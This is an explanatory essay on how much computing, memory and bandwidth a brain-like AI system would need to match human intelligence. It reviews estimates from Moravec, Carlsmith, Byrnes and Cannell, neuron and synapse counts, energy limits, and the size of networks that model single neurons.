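# How small a brain-like artificial system could be and still match human intelligence

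## What the question asks and the quantities it turns on

A brain-like artificial system is a machine that learns and processes information using the brain's principles, without necessarily copying its cells. Researchers have argued for decades over how much hardware such a system would need to reach human-level general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and do the range of cognitive tasks a human can, at about human speed. They measure the hardware in neuron-like units, connections, arithmetic operations per second or memory, and their estimates differ greatly.

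Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, has said he would not be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got a general intelligence running on a home computer from 1995 (quoted in Byrnes 2023, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*). Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, in a survey for Open Philanthropy (2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*). Some published estimates are far higher. In 2018 the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10^29 operations per second, about a trillion times the speed of Fugaku, a billion-dollar supercomputer from 2020.

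Much of this gap comes from people answering different questions. The rest comes from how little anyone knows about the brain, including some of its most basic quantities.

### The brain in numbers

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre to synapses, the junctions with other cells. There, the spike usually triggers the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of this effect as a single number, the synaptic weight.

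The usual count of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion, from *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009). Her group dissolves brain tissue into an even soup of cell nuclei, stains the neurons' nuclei a different colour from the rest, and counts the nuclei in samples under a microscope. Earlier textbooks gave 100 billion, but when the group asked senior neuroscientists in 2007 for the source of that number, none could name one.

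In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the mathematician Goriely (2024) traced the newer figure of 86 billion neurons to just four brains, all male, with counts from 79 to 95 billion. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he could find, of five elderly women, gave an average of 67 billion and an interval of 61 to 73 billion. He considered brain weight, age, sex and undetected errors of method as explanations for the difference, but none of them settled the question.

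Lent, whose group carried out the study of the women, defended the familiar figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), but stressed how hard post-mortem work is and advised caution in using the figure. Christopher von Bartheld, another specialist in cell counts, conceded that no single number fits every brain but held that rough ranges are still useful, according to *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), a post on the blog Darwinian Conservatism. The dispute hardly matters for the hardware question, because the largest count among the nine brains is only about 1.5 times the smallest, and the women showed no cognitive impairment, even though one of them had only 62 billion neurons.

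Which parts of the brain are counted makes a bigger difference. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which language and abstract thought depend, accounts for 82% of the brain's mass but only about 16 billion neurons, or 19% of the total, by Herculano-Houzel's figures. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head best known for coordinating movement, has 10% of the mass and 69 billion neurons. Counting the whole brain therefore gives about five times as many neurons as someone would start from if they thought the cortex did nearly all the relevant work. Estimates for the cortex also vary. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons.

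Synapses are harder to count than cells. Scientific American's *The brain, solved* gives about 100 trillion (10^14), while Carlsmith gives a range of 10^14 to 10^15. Byrnes prefers the lower end. He traces the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that assumes every neuron has the thousands of synapses typical of one large type of cortical cell.

Firing rates add uncertainty of the same size. Carlsmith puts the average between 0.1 and 1 spike per second, whereas several older estimates assumed 10 or 100. Multiplying his synapse count by his firing rate gives between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. This range spans a factor of 100, and it doesn't include the uncertainty about how much computation each spike represents.

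The brain runs on about 20 watts; *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so a fixed power supply limits how many bits a brain can erase per second.

### Units, parameters and operations

An artificial neural network consists of neuron-like units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Since a weight governs how strongly one unit affects another, people often compare a parameter to a synapse. If one parameter corresponds to one synapse, a network the size of a human brain would have between 10^14 and 10^15 parameters.

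A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine performs each second. Memory is the space a system needs for its parameters and working data. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can fetch from that memory each second.

A small example shows how these quantities are related. A network of 1,000 units with 100 inputs each has 100,000 connections, and so 100,000 weights. Updating every unit once takes one multiplication and one addition per connection, or 200,000 FLOP, so 10 updates a second take 2 million FLOP/s. At two bytes each, the weights fill 200 kilobytes. A chip that fetches every weight for each update needs a bandwidth of 2 megabytes per second.

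If each of the 1,000 units has 200 inputs instead of 100, the connections, memory, operations and bandwidth all double. If each unit keeps 100 inputs but updates 20 times a second, the operations and bandwidth double and the memory stays the same. We can therefore tell very little from a neuron count alone about what computer could replace those neurons.

The same arithmetic applied to the brain, with two operations and two bytes per synapse, gives a low-end estimate of 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s and 200 terabytes of weights. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card that Byrnes discusses, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s and fetches about 10^12 bytes per second. It has four times the computing speed needed, but only a twentieth of the bandwidth, even if it fetched a weight only when a spike arrived. The 200 terabytes of weights would also far exceed its memory. Whether a machine has to store something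 for every synapse is in dispute, and the memory and bandwidth it needs depend heavily on the answer.

Carlsmith estimates only FLOP/s. He assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate, but warns that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling. One of his examples is a brain simulation run by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the wiring at every time step, which required more computation but less storage.

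Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token. The number of active parameters largely determines the operations per token, but all the parameters still have to be held in memory.

### Four distinctions

Running a system takes far less computing than training it. Running compute is measured as a rate, in FLOP/s, and training compute as a total, in FLOP. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. A computer could therefore be fast enough to run a human-level system but far too slow to train one. Most of the well-known figures, including Carlsmith's and Byrnes's, are for running a system.

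A second confusion is between an amount that is enough and the minimum needed. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to build a brick bridge over a river and knows of only one existing bridge there. Suppose that bridge contains 100,000 bricks. The builder then knows that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether 50,000 would be, because the number of bricks in one bridge doesn't establish the minimum.

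The brain is the only system with human-level intelligence that anyone has been able to study, so estimates based on it are estimates of what would be enough. Estimating the minimum needed takes a different sort of argument, which very few people have offered. The closest in Carlsmith's survey is a suggestion from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and also use most of the brain's resources. If he is right, the brain's own size is close to the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

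Copying a brain is also different from matching what it does. An emulation reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing the causes inside it, and the computing power it needs depends on how detailed the copy is. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in a 2008 study that Carlsmith cites, estimated that a model of whole populations of neurons would need 10^15 FLOP/s and one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules would need 10^43, a difference of 28 orders of magnitude.

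Byrnes compares the problem to emulating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful software copy struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Less faithful copies had already run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, with a few patches. Someone who only wants to play the games doesn't need the perfect copy. Similarly, a machine that has to perform human tasks need not reproduce every process in a neuron, although nobody yet knows which processes it could safely leave out.

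The answer also depends on the stage of development. The first human-level system might be inefficient and barely run on the largest computers available, while later versions could need far less computing power. Byrnes asks about the hardware needed three years after the method becomes widely known. Yudkowsky's remark about the 1995 home computer concerns a much later stage, and he did not know whether getting fairly close to that limit would take a hundred years or a thousand. His guess is about the ultimate lean architecture, a design that reaches human-level performance with far fewer units, connections or operations than the brain has. It could be correct and still be useless as a forecast of the first such machine.

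### What counts as human-level

Estimates also differ in what the system must be able to do. The table compares four of them. The Metaculus entry is the median forecast of 108 people on that prediction website in January 2023, when Byrnes was writing.

| Estimate | Hardware for running | What the system must do | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A home computer from 1995 | General intelligence, with no test specified | After perhaps a century or more of improvement |
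| Byrnes | One RTX 4090 gaming card, with 75% confidence | Invent science and technology as well as John von Neumann could, at human speed | Three years after the method is widely known |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 FLOP/s, more likely than not enough | Any cognitive task that a typical human brain can perform | None given; assumes the right software exists |
| Metaculus | 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s | A test of parity with humans that Byrnes considers far easier than his own | Five years after the first demonstration |

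Von Neumann was among the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, so Byrnes has set his bar well above the ordinary person. Carlsmith's bar instead covers a broad range of tasks, such as writing code within an hour to solve a complex software problem, or taking a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*. He asks for enough computing to do any one such task, which is less demanding than asking for a single machine with every human's best skill at once. He leaves out consciousness, and where a task needs a body he counts only the brain's share of the work.

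Byrnes has the hardest explicit test in the table, yet his hardware figure is more than three orders of magnitude below the Metaculus median. He suggests that an enormous language model with few new ideas in it might pass the Metaculus test by brute force. He is confident that originality like von Neumann's would take important new ideas, and he expects the resulting algorithms to run on much less hardware. If so, the difficulty of the test affects which kind of machine a forecaster has in mind, which in turn affects the hardware figure. Byrnes admits that this explanation is speculative, but it means that the two figures should not be read as rival measurements of the same thing.

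### Why people ask

Open Philanthropy wanted Carlsmith's estimate as one input to forecasts of when AI systems will match people at various tasks. Byrnes is more concerned with control. If a human-level system needs thousands of specialised chips, few organisations can run one, and a government that wants to monitor them knows which buildings to watch. If a gaming card is enough, that kind of monitoring is close to hopeless. By his figures, about 130,000 RTX 4090s had apparently been sold by early 2023, mostly to individuals. The answer also determines how much existing hardware could run the right algorithm almost as soon as somebody found it. Researchers call this stock a compute overhang, and some argue that an early discovery would be safer than a late one because the stock grows every year. Byrnes thinks this argument is very weak if he is right about the gaming card, because the chips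 are already in circulation.

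## The view that it takes about as much computing as a brain does

One way to estimate the hardware needed is to work out how much computing a brain does and assume that a machine with the same abilities would need about as much, whether or not it copies neurons. The best-known estimates made this way are 10^14 and 10^15 operations per second.

### Scaling up from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec reached 10^14 by starting from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eyeball. Biologists understand the retina unusually well, and Moravec knew from his own field how much computing a robot needs to do a similar job.

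Moravec estimated that matching the human brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second, a figure he reached by scaling up from the retina. A million fibres carry the retina's output to the brain, and he treated each fibre as signalling edges or movement in one small patch of the image. He estimated that the retina processes about ten of these million-point images per second, which makes 10 million detections per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied the retina's figure by 100,000.

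Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the figures agree. But he gave no measurement of that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the agreement adds little support to his estimate.

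The step from retina to brain is the weakest part of Moravec's argument. By his counts, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would lower the estimate to 10^12. A version of his argument quoted in the Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* scales by weight. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina's processing tissue, which brings the estimate back to nearly 10^14.

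Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second works out to 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time, so it already assumes that a machine can skip much of what individual neurons do.

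Moravec also treated the 10^14 figure as a minimum. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) placed animals and machines on a chart according to the "smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behavior". At best, the retina argument shows that 10^14 would be enough, not that it is the smallest amount that would work. It assumes a hundred instructions per detection because the vision programs of the time used that many, and nobody had shown that fifty wouldn't do.

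Moravec believed that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers. In an exchange about the paper (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson suggested that if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec thought the founders of AI had made a giant mistake in trying to reach full intelligence by reproducing only conscious thought. He argued that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as a huge store of knowledge.

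His paper forecast that cheap machines would reach 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s. The RTX 4090 gaming card came close, at about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, although an instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same unit.

### Adding up the brain's signals

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer survey, Carlsmith (2020) describes four methods of estimating how many FLOP/s it would take to match the brain's performance. He gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match that performance.

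He decides how much detail is enough by looking at the signals between cells. A process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

Most of the signals in the textbook picture are spikes arriving at synapses, so Carlsmith counts those first. He bases his range for the average firing rate, 0.1 to 1 spike per second, mainly on the brain's energy supply. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 if every assumption errs towards spikes that use little energy. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body does. The experts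 Carlsmith consulted tended to assume rates of 1 to 10, which may be partly because electrodes are more likely to pick up active cells. On one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all.

The low estimate for the number of operations per spike is 1 FLOP, because the simplest model just adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The addition needn't be very precise. A standard FLOP uses 32 bits, but most estimates put the precision of a synapse's strength at 5 bits or fewer, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

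The high end, 100 FLOP, allows for details that a single addition leaves out. Synapses release their chemicals unreliably, and the effect of a spike takes time to build up and fade. Sarpeshkar, whose 2010 estimate Carlsmith cites, allowed 40 FLOP for the buildup and fading alone.

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
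| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The middle of the range, in powers of ten, is 10^15, which is also Carlsmith's median for the computing needed to run this type of brain model.

The multiplication assumes that a synapse needs no computation when no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that is 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, each of which may take several FLOP. Carlsmith regards the extra updates as an engineering problem and doesn't think the brain's abilities depend on them.

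A neuron also has to turn its inputs into spikes, which may take roughly as much computing as its synapses do. Each neuron has thousands of synapses, but the average synapse receives at most one spike per second, while a simulation may have to check every neuron a thousand times per second. For 10^11 neurons, one operation per neuron every 10 milliseconds comes to 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents across a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per neuron every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith uses this model as his upper end, though he thinks it is probably more than is needed. The range for firing decisions is therefore 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same as for synapses.

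Whether such simple models are adequate depends heavily on dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its input, because they can transform signals on the way to the cell body. Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers at the time, gave Carlsmith a reason to think that modelling this adds little computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A model without dendrites adds them up at 1 FLOP each, then applies one nonlinear function, meaning one whose output isn't simply proportional to its input. If the function takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010. If the inputs are instead grouped onto ten branches of 100, each with its own nonlinear function, and the results are combined at the cell body, the total rises to 1,120, an increase of 11%. A neuron can't have more of these branches than it has inputs, so even in the extreme case the total can rise only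 about elevenfold.

Carlsmith points out a gap in this argument. It compares two models that both do work for every input at every time step, whereas his synapse budget counts only the spikes that arrive. If a program had to recompute every dendritic branch each millisecond, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could raise the total by a similar factor. He thinks dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty in this part of the estimate. One deep-network model of a single neuron would imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

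Learning also takes computing, because connections change with experience. New connections grow too rarely to matter much. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, formed and vanished over two weeks. Existing synapses change in strength faster, but neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain makes those changes. The standard training method for artificial networks takes about twice as much computing as running the same network without learning, and three of the experts Carlsmith consulted favoured a similar ratio for the brain.

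Brain cells also signal in other ways, such as through chemicals that diffuse between cells, direct electrical contacts, and the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Carlsmith accepts that these may matter to performance. He doubts that they add much to the total, because each is slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant than the spikes he has already counted, but he presents this as a guess.

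Earlier estimates made by multiplying the number of synapses by firing rates range from 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. Their agreement offers limited reassurance because, as Carlsmith notes, they share one approach and differ mainly in the counts they use. If the approach is wrong, all of them are poor guides. He also describes an experiment that gives reason for caution about relying on current neuroscience. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the field's standard methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor that engineers understand completely. The methods found interesting patterns in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

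### Scaling up from programs that can see

Carlsmith's second method, which he calls functional, is Moravec's method with newer programs. It takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computing needed for that job to the whole brain.

Deep neural networks can now predict how the retina's output cells will fire, and they do better than various other models on natural images, but they need far more computation. Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate is that extending them to a million output cells would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, while Moravec estimated 10^9 for the retina. Part of the gap arises because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It can also anticipate where a moving object will go, signal that something expected did not appear, and adapt to different lighting. But the networks may also use many more operations than necessary, since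 nobody designed them to be as small as possible.

The scaling factor is uncertain too. The brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up from Moravec's starting point therefore gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain, and scaling up from the networks gives 10^16 to 10^20. Together these estimates span eight orders of magnitude, even though the retina is one of the best understood parts of the nervous system. It is also an odd part to generalise from, because it is more specialised and less able to change with experience than the rest of the brain. Carlsmith takes the higher figures as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 is too low.

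Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10^9 FLOP to label a picture. People can recognise about ten images per second, so keeping up with them takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then guesses how much of the visual cortex does comparable work, and how much bigger the program would have to be to match people fully. His middle guesses are 1% and a factor of 100, which give 10^12 FLOP/s for 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so that 1% is between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, and matching the whole brain would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His lower and higher guesses widen the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

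Carlsmith calls these guesses "very made-up", but they give a rough sense of what a much higher figure would require. Getting well above 10^17 would mean assuming that the classifier, running at ten images per second, uses only about a thousandth of the computing needed to model 1% of the primary visual cortex. He counts this as weak evidence that his range isn't far too low.

### Limits from energy and communication

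The third method uses a physical limit to estimate the most computing a brain could do. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, this is roughly 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts uses 20 joules each second, enough to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits.

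Ordinary computers erase bits whenever they do arithmetic. If each FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer using as much power as the brain could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The figure drops to about 10^21 for 8-bit operations, and to about 10^19 for today's multiplier circuits, which erase many more bits per operation.

This isn't a strict limit on the computing needed to match a brain, because computation doesn't have to erase bits. In theory, a machine that keeps enough intermediate results to run every step backwards could do arbitrarily complicated computations with very few erasures. Landauer's principle doesn't rule out that the brain does something similar. Carlsmith therefore also relies on the claim that the brain erases many more bits per second than the number of FLOP/s a computer would need to match it. Several experts he spoke to were quite confident of this, though not all were.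 He thinks the best support for it comes from how much energy we should expect biological hardware to waste, an argument that hardly depends on Landauer's principle. So he considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that matching the brain takes more computing than these ceilings.

The fourth method estimates how much computing the brain does from how much information it moves around. A processor that can't get data in and out fast enough sits idle, so a sensible design keeps communication and computation roughly in balance. Paul Christiano loosely estimated that the brain's communication capacity is comparable to or even lower than that of a V100, a $10,000 chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. That would suggest the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

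AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, got a much higher answer. It used a standard test of how quickly a computer can follow links in a random network. Eight leading supercomputers could do 500 to 600 FLOP/s of arithmetic for each link they could follow per second. Counting each spike through a synapse as one link, the group put the brain at 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second, and so at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This result isn't independent of the mechanistic method, because both start with the same count of spikes through synapses. AI Impacts multiplies that count by about 500, a ratio taken from supercomputers, while Carlsmith multiplies it by 1 to 100. Carlsmith vetted neither estimate and discusses the method mainly to encourage further work.

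### What Carlsmith concludes

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s could match the human brain's performance with the right software, which might be very hard to create. He thinks it unlikely (under 10%) that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. Considering speed alone, ten V100 GPUs would supply 10^15 FLOP/s, while 10^21 FLOP/s is about 2,500 times what the Fugaku supercomputer can do.

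Both probabilities express his personal confidence after weighing conflicting arguments. He trained in philosophy, and he cautions that the more than 30 experts he consulted were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low estimates. The figures date from 2020, and Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now notes that some of the work's content may be outdated.

Carlsmith's numbers estimate how much computing would be enough, and he warns that the minimum could be lower than all of them. He finds the reasons for going below the range of 10^13 to 10^17 more persuasive than the reasons for going above it. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Evolution was also limited to brains that could grow, feed themselves and fit inside a skull, and it could not start again with a new design. He adds that it is generally easier to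 show that an amount is enough than that it is required.

### Whether the brain leaves anything to save

Anyone who believes that human-level intelligence takes as much computing as a brain does needs a reason to think that the brain isn't wasteful. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computing hardware, argues that the brain is close to the physical limits for a machine of its size and power, leaving aside exotic technology, and that its circuits are probably efficient too. If he is right, human-level AI can't use much less computing than a brain, and it will end up looking much like one.

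Most of Cannell's calculation concerns energy. The brain contains about 10^9 metres of wiring. He treats a wire as a row of tiles a nanometre long, about the wavelength of an electron, and assumes that a signal uses the energy of one reliable bit to cross each tile. He sets that energy at about 10^-19 joules, a few dozen times the Landauer minimum, because a bit held with only the minimum energy would be wrong half the time. At 10 bits per second, all the wiring uses about 1 watt.

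Synapses compute with charged particles whose behaviour is partly random, so they need many particles to average out the noise. Each extra bit of precision requires four times as many particles, so 8 bits take 4^8, or about 65,000. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000 and gets 10^-15 joules per operation. At 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second, the synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, so Cannell places it within about a factor of ten of the limit.

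Several critics reject Cannell's model of a wire. One objects that electrons in a metal behave as waves and can pass through an orderly crystal without losing energy at every atom, so a signal need not lose energy at every nanometre. Another cites ten-gigabit Ethernet, which carries 10^10 bits per second over 100 metres of ordinary network cable, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 × 10^-21 joules per bit per nanometre, between a fiftieth and a twentieth of Cannell's figure. Cannell replied that his model correctly predicts the electrical capacitance of a typical wire, which he thought was unlikely to be a coincidence. Measured losses in the wiring of real chips also fit his figure well. The cable shows that no law of nature requires losses as large as Cannell's figure, but the figure may still be about right for wires thin enough to pack into a chip or a brain.

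A different objection disputes how much energy a computer must lose to be reliable. A machine can use plenty of energy to hold a bit safely and still lose very little of it as heat when the bit changes, and only the lost energy counts against the thermodynamic limit. On this view, reliable computing much closer to the Landauer minimum is possible in principle, and the brain looks wasteful by comparison.

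The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues seem to contradict Cannell. According to Carlsmith, they estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of minimum. Laughlin's is close to the Landauer limit for a single bit, whereas Cannell's minimum for one synaptic operation is about 300,000 times that limit. A brain could therefore be near the limit for devices that compute with noisy charges at 8-bit precision and still be far from the limit for handling bits.

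Other critics accept the physics but deny that energy is what limits an artificial system. They point out that a bird flies far on few calories, but an airliner is much faster and jet fuel is cheap. One critic imagines a human-level system with a power bill of $2,000 a year and calls the cost negligible. Cannell conceded that a machine a hundred or a thousand times less efficient than the brain would still be practical.

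The energy a system uses is the number of operations it performs multiplied by the energy each one takes. The calculations for wires and synapses deal only with the energy per operation, so they don't settle how many operations intelligence takes. If half the connections in a network contributed nothing, a chip that performed every operation with the least energy physics allows would still waste half its energy. One reply to Cannell similarly argues that if animals' brains are as close to the physical limits as ours, then efficiency isn't what makes humans more capable, and better algorithms might achieve a great deal on the same hardware.

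Cannell's claim about the number of operations depends on a separate argument about circuits. People can recognise what they see in a tenth of a second to a second. Neurons are slow, so that leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps, and he infers that the brain recognises an image in close to the fewest steps possible. He adds that artificial networks trained on natural images develop early layers much like those of the visual cortex, as one would expect if both had found a good solution. He admits that it is difficult to say anything definitive about circuits.

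But an algorithm with few sequential steps can still need many operations. One critic gives the example of a programmer who has to calculate a sine in two ticks of a computer's clock, which is possible only by storing a giant table of answers. With 200 ticks, a short formula works and needs almost no memory. The brain is also short of time. An algorithm that took 1,000 sequential steps for each image, but far fewer operations overall, would be too slow for neurons and practical on a chip whose clock runs a million times faster. Cannell answered that doing the work in parallel, with memory close at hand, generally saves energy because data doesn't have to travel. He accepted that the parallel version of an algorithm tends to need slightly more computing. His answer thus defends the brain's energy use, though the objection was about its number of operations.

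Energy does cap that number. If an 8-bit synaptic operation takes at least 10^-15 joules, then the brain's 20 watts can power no more than 2 × 10^16 of them per second, about 50,000 times less than the 10^21 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks a machine is unlikely to need. The cap would be higher if the operations were less precise and used less energy, or if each synapse took many FLOP to imitate. Even so, Cannell's physics better supports the claim that 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough than the claim that a machine couldn't manage with 10^13.

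## The view that it takes more than counting neurons suggests

Carlsmith's estimate for the brain's synapses has an upper limit of 10^17 FLOP/s because he allows at most 100 operations per incoming spike. A real neuron may do much more computation than that on its inputs. If a single neuron does as much computation as a whole artificial network, then matching neurons to neuron-like units, or synapses to parameters, will badly underestimate how large the machine must be.

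### How many units one neuron is worth

The best-known evidence comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), who trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a simulated neuron would fire. Their paper, *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, was published in the journal *Neuron* in 2021. They began with an easy target, the integrate-and-fire model, which adds its inputs to a total that leaks away over time and fires when that total crosses a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit between input and output predicted the model's spikes almost perfectly from the previous 80 milliseconds of input.

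Their main target was a detailed model of a rat pyramidal cell, a large type of cortical neuron. This model uses thousands of equations to describe the cell's branching dendrites and the currents through their membranes. The researchers fed it random spikes, recorded its output, and trained networks to reproduce that output from the same input. Ordinary networks failed, however wide or deep they were. A good fit required a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters to a sliding window of recent input, with seven layers of 128 channels each. This network still ran several orders of magnitude faster than the equations it replaced.

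Seven layers of 128 units each make 896 units. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute at the Hebrew University (ELSC), equates one cortical neuron with around 600 to 900 classical artificial neurons.

Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor. The current through an NMDA receptor depends on the local voltage, so the effect of one synapse depends on the activity of nearby synapses, and the current lasts tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these currents from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to match it. Human neurons seem harder still. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, networks of a given size predict human cells less accurately than rat cells, because human dendrites are larger and more branched and their NMDA currents respond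 more steeply to voltage.

The network that simulates one neuron has about 10 million parameters. Running it once for every millisecond of simulated time, at two operations per parameter, takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Simulating all 86 billion neurons in a brain this way would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is more than Carlsmith thinks a machine is likely to need.

Most of that size was due to the choice of network. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that a convolutional network was poorly suited to the job and designed a model that works more like a neuron. It has a set of memory units whose contents fade at learned rates, and a small network with one hidden layer that combines new input with those contents. This model reached the same accuracy on the same data with about 53,000 parameters. A second version first adds up inputs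 that sit near each other on a dendrite, and needs only about 8,000.

The table applies the same arithmetic to each model. The totals are rough, because the number of operations doesn't follow the number of parameters exactly.

| Model of one neuron | Parameters | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 10 million | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 5 × 10^19 |
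| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 | 9 × 10^18 |
| Leaky memory neuron with branches | 8,000 | 10^18 |

The simulated cell is the same in every row, yet the estimate falls by a factor of more than 1,000, so the first network's size was a very poor measure of the cell's complexity. Even the last row may not be the minimum, because one variant with 5,329 parameters still passed the accuracy threshold.

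Even 10^18 is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, but that figure comes from treating every neuron in the brain as a large pyramidal cell. Using the smallest model in the table for only the cortex's 16 billion neurons would take about 3 × 10^17. The model also recalculates every cell each millisecond, including cells that have received almost no input. At Carlsmith's firing rates, a cell with the model's 1,278 inputs would receive at most about one spike per millisecond, so a careful program could skip some of these calculations.

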